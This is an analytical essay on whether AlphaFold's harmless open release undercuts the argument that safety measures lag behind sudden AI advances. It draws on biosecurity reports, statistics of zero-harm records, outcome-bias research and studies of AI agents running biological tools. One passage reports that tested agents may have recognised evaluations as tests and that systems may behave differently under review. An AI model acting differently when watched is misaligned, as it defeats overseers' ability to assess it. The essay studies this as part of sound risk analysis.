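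Because RoseTTAFold existed, a delay in releasing AlphaFold would have done less harm, just as AlphaFold deserves less of the blame for design tools. If DeepMind had spent another year on review, scientists could have used RoseTTAFold in the meantime. They would have lost AlphaFold's extra accuracy and the ready-made database, which would have been a real loss, but a smaller one than losing a year of all the benefits in the table. Supporters are inconsistent if they credit AlphaFold with everything scientists did with it but excuse it from the risks because a rival was close behind. Critics make the same mistake if they blame AlphaFold for all the risks but discount its benefits because of that rival.

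A rule that bound every developer would have kept the capability from attackers for longer, but also from researchers working on malaria. Rivera studied managed access, in which developers control who may use a tool and how. He concluded that it probably wasn't the right approach for the design tools of 2025, because it would make them harder for other scientists to improve and because specialists hadn't yet defined the threats it was meant to stop. He worked for a consortium of engineering biologists, a field with an interest in easy access, but his argument applies more strongly to AlphaFold, which can't design anything.

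### Would anyone have noticed?

DeepMind can't see what most people do with AlphaFold. Once a model is open, anyone can copy it and run it on a private computer, and Rivera says there is no effective way to monitor its use. Griffin and colleagues say that DeepMind tracks AlphaFold's adoption and impact, but the results they report are beneficial uses and obstacles to wider use. Misuse is harder to track because someone building a weapon has strong reasons to hide it, while scientists have good reasons to publish useful results and mention AlphaFold.

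Governments may know more than they disclose. Bengio and colleagues point out that relevant data are often classified, particularly data on how states use AI. Laws and treaties also restrict experiments on how much AI would help someone make a weapon, so researchers usually study harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

RAND says no dedicated global observatory monitors biological AI tools, and it is building one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts from universities, industry and government who met in June 2025 found bottlenecks in identifying threats from AI in biology, especially deliberate misuse.

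How much the clean record tells us depends on the kind of harm. The table gives rough judgements.

| Possible event | Would the public probably learn of it? | Would anyone link it to AlphaFold? |
|---|---|---|
| A large deliberate attack | Yes, though perhaps not that it was deliberate | Only if investigators found the attackers' records |
| A plot that police stopped | Often, through a trial | Possibly, from seized computers |
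| A secret state weapons programme | Probably not for many years | Very unlikely |
| Help to a hazardous design tool | Yes, if its developers published their methods | Yes, in that case |

A protein carries no trace of the program used to study it. If investigators found a modified toxin, they might be able to show that it was artificial, but they would have trouble showing that its makers had used AlphaFold, let alone needed it. Attackers might also use a dozen programs that each saved them a few weeks, in which case no single program would clearly have caused the harm.

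Harm could also take longer than five years to appear. A weapons programme that began using AlphaFold in 2021 might still be testing its products. Deliberate biological attacks were extremely rare even before AlphaFold, so a few years without one would be likely whether or not the tool made attacks slightly easier. The record does make it very unlikely that AlphaFold quickly let many untrained people cause serious harm, because a change that large would have been difficult to miss.

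### What "cost little" can mean in late 2026

Direct misuse of AlphaFold has caused no publicly known harm, and the tool did little to make such misuse easier. In that sense, it is reasonable to say that its release has done little harm. The argument about practical barriers supports this better than the lack of known harm does, because it would hold even if some misuse had gone unnoticed. It would be too strong to say that the release did no harm, because it made at least one family of design tools easier to build, and nobody outside governments can say whether a state has used AlphaFold in weapons research.

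AlphaFold's release could also become more dangerous, because other technology may make old tools more useful to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries that general AI agents could operate specialised biological tools for people who lack the expertise. It is mainly concerned about tools that help design or modify biological material, so AlphaFold itself would probably matter less than BindCraft or its successors. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an August report from RAND calls AI-enabled biological weapons a potentially catastrophic risk, but one that is manageable if governments, scientists and companies develop suitable safeguards. If they fail to do so and someone uses a design tool in an attack, AlphaFold's release will deserve some of the blame, in proportion to how much sooner it made that tool available.

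## How much can one harmless case prove?

The lack of known harm from AlphaFold is very weak evidence about whether safety measures lag dangerously behind sudden advances. A hazardous capability can be released carelessly and cause no harm by luck, and AlphaFold was probably not very hazardous. But many harmless cases together could be strong evidence, so people who accept the lag argument can't ignore them.

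### Comparing two predictions

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only as far as it was more probable under that hypothesis. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation if B is true})}{P(\text{observation if A is true})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't help anyone choose between A and B. If someone first thought A and B equally likely and the ratio is 2, they should now think B is twice as likely as A.

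The numbers in this example are invented. A jump in capabilities is "unreviewed" here if no outside body had to approve its release, as with AlphaFold. Under hypothesis A, unreviewed jumps in hazardous capabilities cause serious harm 50% of the time, and under hypothesis B they do so 5% of the time. Under both hypotheses, harmless capabilities never cause serious harm.

If AlphaFold was certainly hazardous, the chance of seeing no harm was 95% under B and 50% under A, a ratio of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 in favour of B. Someone who began at even odds would move to about 66% for B, which is a modest shift.

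Now suppose there was only a 10% chance that AlphaFold was hazardous. Under A, the chance of serious harm was half of that, or 5%, so the chance of no harm was 95%. Under B, the chance of no harm was 99.5%. The ratio falls to 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05, so the absence of harm is almost no evidence for B over A. Someone who began at even odds would move to about 51% for B.

Someone who believes A learns more about AlphaFold than about the lag argument from the lack of harm. Their estimate of the chance that AlphaFold was hazardous falls from 10% to 5.3%. So supporters of the lag argument who reply that AlphaFold can't have been very dangerous are drawing the correct inference if they already doubted the hazard in 2021. The reply is an excuse if they were sure at the time that the release was dangerous.

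The example also assumes that any serious harm from AlphaFold would be publicly known. But some kinds of misuse could stay hidden, and we know only that there is no *publicly known* harm. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of B for different assumptions about hazard and detection.

| Chance that AlphaFold was hazardous | Serious harm would always become known | Serious harm would become known half the time |
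|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Only the product of the two chances affects the ratio. If AlphaFold was certainly hazardous but harm would come to light only 10% of the time, the ratio is 1.05. It is the same if AlphaFold had a 10% chance of being hazardous and any harm was certain to come to light.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, which may be impossible to measure. Under these two hypotheses the ratio can't exceed 1.9, and any real doubt about hazard or detection moves it towards 1. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, the view that statisticians should only compare how strongly evidence supports different hypotheses, and only where the likelihoods are completely objective. A strict likelihoodist would refuse to calculate a ratio for AlphaFold at all, which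 seems too demanding when a rough ratio is enough.

*BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, raises a different objection, that one hypothesis can be less likely than another without there being evidence against either. This is a fair point about AlphaFold, because a third hypothesis, that hazardous jumps never cause harm, predicts the clean record even better than B does, and hardly anyone believes it. A ratio of 1.9 would therefore not show that B is true. Whether the record is evidence against A, without comparing A to B, depends on which rates of harm the record can rule out.

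### What zero harms can rule out

Suppose that a fraction *p* of hazardous jumps cause serious harm, and that *n* comparable and independent cases have all turned out harmless. The chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians often rule out values of *p* that would make the observed run less than 5% probable. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

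| Harmless cases in a row | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

With one case, the limit is 95%. Even if 19 out of 20 hazardous jumps caused serious harm, one in 20 would not, and AlphaFold could have been that one. It would take five harmless cases to rule out hypothesis A's rate of 50%, and 59 to bring the limit down to hypothesis B's rate of 5%. These numbers assume that every case was hazardous and that people would have noticed any harm. (Whether other technologies are similar enough to count as comparable cases is a separate problem.)

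Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has had no serious complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend estimating the maximum risk by dividing 3 by the number of patients. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%. This shortcut, which comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, works only for more than about 30 patients. Smaller numbers need the exact formula, because the shortcut would give a maximum risk of 300% for one patient.

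An upper limit on the rate of harm is not an estimate of it, so a 95% limit doesn't mean AlphaFold had a 95% chance of causing a disaster. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits to be cautious can backfire when people make decisions with them. Starting from an assumption meant to express ignorance doesn't help much either, because different assumptions of this kind can lead to conflicting decisions. If we start by treating every rate of harm from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a single harmless case leaves a one in three chance that the next case will cause harm. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, leaves a one in four chance, and neither calculation uses any information about proteins.

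The paper recommends using all the available information. For AlphaFold, that mostly means information about the practical barriers to misuse. Someone who is convinced by the case for those barriers already had good reason in July 2021 to expect no harm, and five years without apparent harm add little to that case.

### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to give a good result more weight than it deserves. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people judged others' decisions after learning the outcomes. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

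One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Near the end, the researchers started asking students whether outcomes should count. Seven of the eight said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

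Twenty students is a very small sample, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The gap between the ratings was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Some of the original students remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a gap of 0.64.

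In a medical case, readers may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description says. Baron and Hershey therefore also asked 40 people to rate choices about bets on a fair roulette wheel, from −30 to 30. In one bet, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. People rated this choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the sure $200 instead, they thought better of him when they learned that the bet would have lost.

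The last experiment is the most relevant to AlphaFold, because it tested whom people would trust with the next decision. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, than after a red one. The classmate who lost and then switched had therefore chosen better than the one who won and then switched. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

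Someone who trusts DeepMind to review its next biology model *because* AlphaFold did no harm may be making the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. What happened after the release doesn't change how good DeepMind's consultation with outside experts was. If the police had caught a terrorist using AlphaFold in 2023, many people would probably call the same consultation reckless.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, if the person judging the decision doesn't have that information. They designed their experiments to rule this out, but it can apply to AlphaFold because DeepMind doesn't appear to have published its risk assessment. The clean record makes it slightly more likely that the assessment was sound. AlphaFold's technical limits are better evidence for the experts' judgement that the risk was low, and they would still support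 that judgement if someone had later managed to do harm despite the low risk.

### Was AlphaFold a near miss?

People most easily overlook luck when a disaster almost happened. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. Both the students and the people with professional experience of space missions rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed.

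In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley think the danger felt smaller to them, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that this feeling comes from associations, while estimates of probability come from following rules. If that's right, someone can know that one harmless release proves little and still feel more relaxed about the next one.

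Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Newswise reports on a hurricane study by Dillon and colleagues that included members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate than people with no such experience.

Leaders may help an organisation recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation from one organisation, so what the leaders said may not have caused the improvement.

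This research probably doesn't apply directly to AlphaFold's release, because the release was likely not a near miss. In a near miss, luck prevents a disaster. A bridge that holds because it is strong enough doesn't count, even if no inspector checked it. AlphaFold's release would count if, for example, an attacker had used AlphaFold and then failed only because of a mistake in the laboratory, but nobody has publicly described anything like that. As far as anyone can tell, AlphaFold stayed harmless because of the practical barriers that the experts had pointed to before the release.

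Someone who accepts hypothesis A could disagree. If AlphaFold had a 10% chance of being hazardous, and hazardous jumps cause serious harm half the time, its release had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, which is not trivial. But the 10% was assumed for the example. The chance that AlphaFold by itself could enable serious harm was probably lower, given what biologists knew in 2021 about the method's limits.

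A better argument is that the institutions were lucky. If the sudden advance had been in predicting which mutations make a virus more dangerous, the developer alone would still have made the release decision. That is a reason to worry about the procedure, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold's fairly safe release nearly caused harm.

The near-miss research is more useful as a warning about what people do after a harmless outcome. A developer deciding whether to publish a protein-design tool may feel safer remembering that everyone could download AlphaFold and nothing bad happened. The design tool might really be safe, but AlphaFold's record provides almost no evidence about that.

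### Counting only the disasters

The argument so far favours people who worry about sudden advances, since it explains why one harmless case shouldn't reassure them much. But a serious objection is that if they treat every harmless case as too weak to matter and every disaster as confirmation, no record could ever count against the claim that safety measures lag behind.

Small likelihood ratios multiply when the cases are independent. Ten harmless releases of capabilities that were certainly hazardous would favour hypothesis B over hypothesis A by about 600 to 1. If each capability had only a 10% chance of being hazardous, ten harmless releases would favour B by just 1.6 to 1, and it would take about 14 to match one harmless release of a certainly hazardous capability. So cases like AlphaFold deserve a little weight.

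Leaving out harmless cases can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there have been 20 sudden, unreviewed releases of certainly hazardous capabilities, and one of them caused serious harm. That disaster favours A by 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 1. Each of the 19 harmless releases favours B by 1.9. Together, the 20 cases favour B by about 20,000 to 1, but an author who described only the disaster would report odds of 10 to 1 for A. Selective reporting can also favour B. If 10 of the 20 had caused harm, a defender of rapid release could write about only the other 10 and claim odds of 600 to 1 for B.

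People select cases this way without meaning to, because disasters get investigated and, as Baron and Hershey remark, we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. There may be dozens of sudden advances that did no harm and that nobody thinks to cite. If so, the familiar cases overstate the rate of harm. But the same lack of inquiry can hide near misses, and a history of near misses would be a reason for concern even if there were few disasters.

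AlphaFold is a fairer example than a case chosen to show that sudden advances are safe. People brought it into the debate because it was sudden, not because it was harmless, and they would surely still have cited it if it had caused a disaster.

The best protection against selecting cases by outcome is to rate their hazard before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise supporters of the lag argument can dismiss every harmless case as never hazardous, while critics can count them all as hazardous. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2025 index of biological AI tools could serve this purpose, since it rated 13 tools as high concern without waiting for anyone to misuse them. Not all of them were sudden advances, so they would test only part of the lag argument. If none of the 13 had caused serious harm by 2035, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about 21%, well below hypothesis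 A's 50%.

Even that result would depend on the 13 cases being independent, and they probably aren't. The tools share DNA suppliers, and the same few people have both the skill and the wish to do harm with them. If all 13 stayed harmless only because no capable attacker tried to use any of them, we would learn little more from them than from one case.

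## Is AlphaFold a fair comparison for general AI systems?

AlphaFold is a reasonable guide to how slowly institutions respond to a sudden advance in AI, but a poor guide to how much harm a general AI system might do in the meantime. AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes from their sequences, whereas a general AI system handles many kinds of task and may act on its own through software tools. The distinction is becoming less clear, though, because general AI agents can now choose and run specialised biological tools.

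### The reference class problem

The reference class problem is that a case belongs to many classes, and each may yield a different forecast. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons is to reach 80. Records for smokers give a lower estimate than records for all 50-year-old women, and records for marathon runners give a higher one. The insurer could look only at women who match her in every respect, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable estimate.

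Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises both for people who define probability as a frequency and for those who define it in other ways, such as a degree of belief, if their theory gives any real guidance about what to expect. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The woman then has one chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and neither is *the* chance. But he concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which to rely on.

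AlphaFold was a sudden jump, a scientific tool, a narrow predictor and an open release. Someone who expects a powerful general AI system to arrive abruptly could class it with AlphaFold, because both would be sudden jumps. Someone else could class AlphaFold with X-ray crystallography and other methods of finding a protein's structure, a group that doesn't include general AI systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five sudden jumps in AI causes serious harm but only one in a thousand new laboratory methods does. AlphaFold's lack of serious harm would then be slightly lucky for a sudden jump but ordinary for a laboratory method.

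More data would help if there were many similar cases. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer, but can't solve it for an individual prediction. A forecast about the first very capable general AI system is an individual prediction, and AlphaFold is only one past case.

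A sensible comparison groups AlphaFold with systems that share features which could have caused the outcome. The month of its announcement, for example, is irrelevant. The timing of safety measures depended on things like how much warning officials had, how worried they were and whether anyone had the authority to require a review. Whether harm followed depended on what AlphaFold could do and what its users still had to do themselves. Because these causes differ, AlphaFold can be a good guide to one outcome and a bad guide to the other.

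### Comparing AlphaFold with an AI agent

The Frontier Model Forum describes AI agents as general models that have memory and can plan, use outside tools and carry out complex tasks by themselves. The table compares AlphaFold with such an agent. The last column shows whether each difference affects the claim that institutions are slow or only the claim that harm follows.

| Property | AlphaFold | General AI agent | Which claim it affects |
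|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One | Many, including some that nobody planned | Both |
| Ability to act | None | Can carry out tasks through software | Harm, and how much delay is tolerable |
| Physical steps before harm | Laboratory work | Laboratory work for biological harm, none for some other kinds | Only harm |
| Skill needed | Enough biology to use a predicted shape | Sometimes only clear instructions in ordinary language | Only harm |
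| Judging the hazard before release | Fairly easy | Hard | Slow institutions |
| Undoing a release | Impossible in practice | Possible if the developer hosts the system, impossible if people can download it | Slow institutions |

If a tool requires laboratory work or a trained user, it is likely to do less damage while rules are missing, but legislators don't write the rules any faster. An AI agent can take over some of the expert work that AlphaFold left to its users, and a cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory. The difference between an agent and AlphaFold is smaller for biological harm, because the agent's user still has to make something physical.

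An AI system's ability to act doesn't slow institutions down, but it can leave them less time to respond. The American executive order with a threshold for biological models came 27 months after AlphaFold's release. That delay may matter little if an attacker would need years in the laboratory anyway. But if an agent could complete a harmful task in a day, a safety measure that arrived a month later would be too late to prevent it.

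AlphaFold was also unusually easy to assess in advance. DeepMind's advisers knew that it produced only one kind of output, and biologists knew roughly what that output was good for. Reviewers of a general system have to consider a huge number of tasks, and the system may not behave normally while they test it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study of seven AI agents, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) warn that the agents may have recognised their tasks as tests. The researchers couldn't say whether this would have made the agents look more or less capable. Testing a general system by itself is also not enough. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a general system and a biological tool may have capabilities together that aren't apparent in either one alone. In this respect, the AlphaFold case probably understates how far institutions could fall behind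 general systems.

In other ways, AlphaFold may overstate how far safety measures would lag behind general AI systems. Politicians pay more attention to general systems because they affect so many parts of life, as the European Union's AI Act shows. Officials also had little reason to hurry over AlphaFold, which specialists thought was low-risk, so their taking years to respond doesn't show that they would take as long over something that alarmed them. DNA screening is a better example of officials acting slowly on a hazard they had long known about.

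A general AI system can be easier to control after release than AlphaFold was. If people reach it only through the developer's servers, the developer can change it, limit who uses it or switch it off, so a late safety measure can still work. Nobody could do that with AlphaFold's code once it was released. Developers also lose this control when they publish a general model for anyone to download. Three of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested were downloadable, and they matched biological tools to their functions about as well as the others.

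A rival can also rebuild a system that its developer keeps private, and this may be easier for narrow tools. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an April 2026 article by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $1 million at 2021 cloud prices, and perhaps as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The expensive part was the Protein Data Bank, which cost around $12 billion over several decades and was already public. Righetti and colleagues note that many biological tools take less effort to build than the leading general models. The developer of a leading general model might therefore keep its lead for longer than the half year or so that DeepMind could have gained by withholding AlphaFold. That would give institutions more time if the developer were willing to delay release.

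AlphaFold is a usable but imperfect guide to how quickly institutions would respond to a general AI system. Some differences between AlphaFold and such a system suggest that institutions would do worse with the general system and others that they would do better, and it is hard to say which matter more. Most of the differences suggest a greater risk of harm from a general system, because it can do more, may need less help from people and can cause some kinds of damage without any physical work. AlphaFold's clean record is therefore little reason to expect a clean record from a general system.

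### Too harmless to be reassuring

People who accept the lag argument can therefore say that AlphaFold was too benign to reassure anyone. Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in 2021, when he blamed bureaucracy for AlphaFold's small effect on the real world. According to the transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expected this bottleneck to remain until some AI could get past it.

Suppose a vaccine takes one day to design and 299 days to test, approve and manufacture. An AI that designed it in an hour would shorten the project by only about 0.3%, because design isn't the bottleneck. An AI that also halved the other 299 days would shorten it by about half. People who had seen only the first AI might conclude that AI makes little difference to vaccines, and would badly underestimate the second.

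If Yudkowsky is right about bottlenecks, AlphaFold's small effect on the world is no reason to expect a small effect from a more general system. In that case, people who expect general AI to be catastrophic and those who expect it to be harmless should both have predicted that AlphaFold would change little outside the laboratory.

Yudkowsky's remark explains AlphaFold's lack of benefits better than its lack of harm. Regulators may delay vaccines, but an attacker wouldn't run clinical trials or wait for approval, so bureaucracy would not have been the main obstacle. An argument that AlphaFold was harmless has to rest on the practical barriers to misuse, which he didn't discuss.

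People who accept Soares's claim about generalisation have another reason not to be reassured by AlphaFold. It has no goals, so it can't show whether trained good behaviour carries over to new situations as well as abilities do. Soares would also discount evidence that is much more relevant, such as years of safe chatbot use. He expects AI systems to do better and better on tests of good behaviour until they become general enough for that behaviour to break down, and he thinks the good results will give people a false sense of security.

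One reader who commented on Soares's essay asked why an AI should not become very good at science well before it learns to pursue goals coherently, even if the two abilities have something in common. The reader drew an analogy to matter and energy, which are equivalent. Someone who predicted before the industrial revolution that mastering energy would soon let people create huge amounts of matter would have been wrong, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. AlphaFold fits this suggestion because it became better than any other program at a hard scientific problem without pursuing any goals. This is only weak evidence against Soares, who is talking about systems that reason well in many fields, because other important problems might require such a system even though this one didn't.

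### Could any harmless case count against the lag argument?

The reply that AlphaFold was too benign to be a fair comparison is suspiciously convenient. If people who argue that safety measures lag behind sudden advances can say the same about every advance that turns out well, no advance could count as evidence against their argument.

This objection is much weaker against someone who rated the hazard before knowing the outcome. Researchers testing whether a drug damages the liver can leave placebo patients out of their count of people exposed to the drug, as long as they recorded who took the placebo before examining anyone's liver. If they decided afterwards that every healthy patient must have taken the placebo, the drug would look dangerous even if it were harmless.

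DeepMind says its advisers assessed AlphaFold's risks before the release, which is the right order. But outsiders have to take the company's word for it, because the assessment seems to have become public only when a spokesperson described it to TIME in July 2022, after a year without known misuse.

Some evidence from 2021 comes from outside DeepMind. Scientists at its partner organisation listed AlphaFold's limits on the day the database opened. Yudkowsky made his remark the same year, although he thinks sudden advances in AI could be catastrophic. His remark is only modest support because he was describing AlphaFold's effects so far, not rating its hazard, but it makes it harder to claim that people who worry about AI started calling AlphaFold harmless only when no disaster came.

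It therefore seems fair to leave AlphaFold out of a count of hazardous jumps. But doing so has consequences that supporters of the lag argument may not like:

- They can't use AlphaFold to suggest that sudden jumps are harmful. They can cite it only as evidence that jumps happen and that institutions respond slowly.
- Their claim becomes narrower. If only jumps in hazardous capabilities are dangerous, an unexpected jump is not alarming by itself, and they have to show separately that the next one will be hazardous.
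- They have to admit that experts can sometimes judge a tool's hazard in time, as DeepMind's advisers seem to have done. If that usually works, developers could review narrow tools before releasing them even when progress is fast.

The last point is probably the most important. It suggests that the lag argument is weaker for narrow tools than for general AI systems, whose hazards are much harder to judge in advance. But it doesn't refute the argument, because one correct judgement about a fairly safe tool doesn't show that the same experts would recognise a dangerous one, or that the developer would listen to them.

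Soares has faced a similar charge that his view is unfalsifiable. He responded by saying in advance what he wouldn't count as evidence. For example, he wrote that if a language model answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, that is little evidence either way about whether alignment is hard. He also said that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI systems passing certain capability milestones without the breakdown he expects. But he couldn't name the milestones and only hoped to recognise them when they came. He admitted that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared.

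Naming the exclusions in advance is much better than making them up afterwards, but critics can still fairly complain that they have nothing to check if nobody can describe the milestone. Soares might still be right, since a true claim can be hard to test, but his claim then has to rest on the arguments for it rather than on a track record.

The argument about slow institutions is easier to test because its two claims, that institutions are too slow and that the delay is dangerous, can be tested separately. Both tests require a capability that specialists had rated as highly hazardous to arrive years ahead of forecasts. If suitable safety measures followed within a few months, that would be evidence against the first claim. Evidence against the second would be measures that took years without serious harm occurring, even though capable people had tried to cause it. AlphaFold tests neither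 claim because specialists rated its hazard as low.

### AI agents that run biological tools

Righetti and colleagues think agents are blurring the division between narrow tools and general AI systems, which the comparison so far has relied on. They reason that an agent that can write code and complete long tasks can also operate specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold. They explain that biosecurity specialists initially treated the two as separate, expecting language models to "raise the floor" by giving novices access to dangerous knowledge, and biological tools to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design worse pathogens.

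Agents were bad at using AlphaFold until recently. Lee and colleagues mention tests from OpenAI's report on its o1 model. A specially trained version of GPT-4o, an older model, completed a task with AlphaFold 10% of the time, and the other models tested, including o1, never succeeded.

The RAND study by Lee and colleagues, published in June 2026, gives a more detailed picture. It first tested whether agents could choose a suitable tool. The researchers wrote 32 questions that asked for a tool with a particular function and 29 that described a research goal and asked which tool would help. They asked each question in two forms, once with a list of 53 tools to choose from and once with no list. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the questions about functions when they had the list, where guessing would rarely have worked. Many scores on the questions about goals were between 30% and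 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. (The two sets covered different material, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much harder it is to apply the knowledge.)

The researchers then gave agents the software for two biological tools, one that makes predictions about mutations and one that designs proteins. The agents had to find their way around the software, supply the right data and run it without help. Agents that attempted the tasks could generally do them, but not reliably. Many attempts followed a sensible plan but failed because of a single mistake, often in handling data. Two of the models the researchers expected to be among the strongest refused so many of the prediction tasks that the results are weak evidence of their ability.

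This is evidence that agents can operate biological tools, but it doesn't show that they can make anything dangerous with them. The researchers did no laboratory work and didn't check whether the designed proteins would function. They had also installed the software beforehand, which can be difficult. Most importantly for judging uplift, they didn't compare the agents with people working without them, so the study can't show how much an agent would help. The study may underestimate what a person and an agent could do together, because the researchers gave each agent one set of instructions and no corrections.

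Other tests suggest a similar pattern. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* introduces a test of whether agents can use several tools, including AlphaFold 3, in a longer protein design project. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists who have at least two years of coding experience. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical steps and had mixed results on steps that required creativity, but they did not automate the whole process. According to Teran's summary of the early studies, AI helps substantially with computational biology but does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory work.

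The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that such agents could help novices and could also help experts develop more advanced threats. The warning draws on conversations with specialists and on published work, including the RAND study and the article by Righetti and colleagues, so the three publications shouldn't count as independent findings. There is good evidence that agents can run biological tools, but evidence about how much this would help an attacker is still limited.

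AI agents that can use biological tools reduce some of the differences between AlphaFold and a general AI system. An agent can supply much of the skill that a user once needed to run a tool and interpret its output. It can also decide when to run the tool and what to do with the result, so the tool becomes part of a system that acts. Agents don't remove the need for laboratory work, which for now is probably the largest obstacle to biological harm.

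Giving an AI agent control of AlphaFold is unlikely to make it very dangerous, because that doesn't turn it into a design tool. Lee and colleagues are seriously concerned only about tools that predict biological function or help people design something new, not about tools that describe or analyse existing biological material. They don't classify AlphaFold 2, but it seems closer to the less worrying kind.

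The change matters more for judging the next narrow tool. In 2021, reviewers could reasonably assume that a trained person would operate AlphaFold and that most people wouldn't know what to do with the output. DeepMind asked its advisers how AlphaFold might interact with future technology, but nobody could test it with agents that didn't exist yet. Reviewers of an open release in 2026 can test the tool with current agents, but people will still be able to download it when agents are much better. A tool that is harmless at release may therefore become harmful a few years later, even if the tool itself doesn't change.

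## Which other cases test the argument better?

Two cases from 2026 test the lag argument better than AlphaFold does. Both involve general AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, which specialists already considered hazardous. In one case, AI agents broke into another company's servers. But neither case clearly shows that a sudden advance in AI was to blame. Two older cases, recombinant DNA in the 1970s and a 2022 drug-discovery study, help answer narrower questions.

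The lag argument holds only if an AI capability advances suddenly, safety measures come too late, people can use the capability (or it can act) in the meantime, and the harm is serious and hard to undo.

### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In November 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a fairly simple way to put recombinant DNA into bacteria, which then copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to give bacteria the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists had worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

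In July 1974, Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. These would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safeguards matched to its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

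The official guidelines came 31 months after Cohen and Boyer's paper. The American executive order that covered biological models came 35 months after AlphaFold's unveiling, so officials were almost as slow in the 1970s. But eight months after the paper, scientists had agreed to hold back the riskiest work until there were rules for it.

A pause like this is easier to apply to experiments than to software that people have already downloaded. The work also took place in a limited number of laboratories, many of which depended on NIH grants. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg thought agreement had been possible partly because most of the scientists worked for public institutions and could speak freely. The companies that build today's most capable AI systems, by contrast, are competing for customers.

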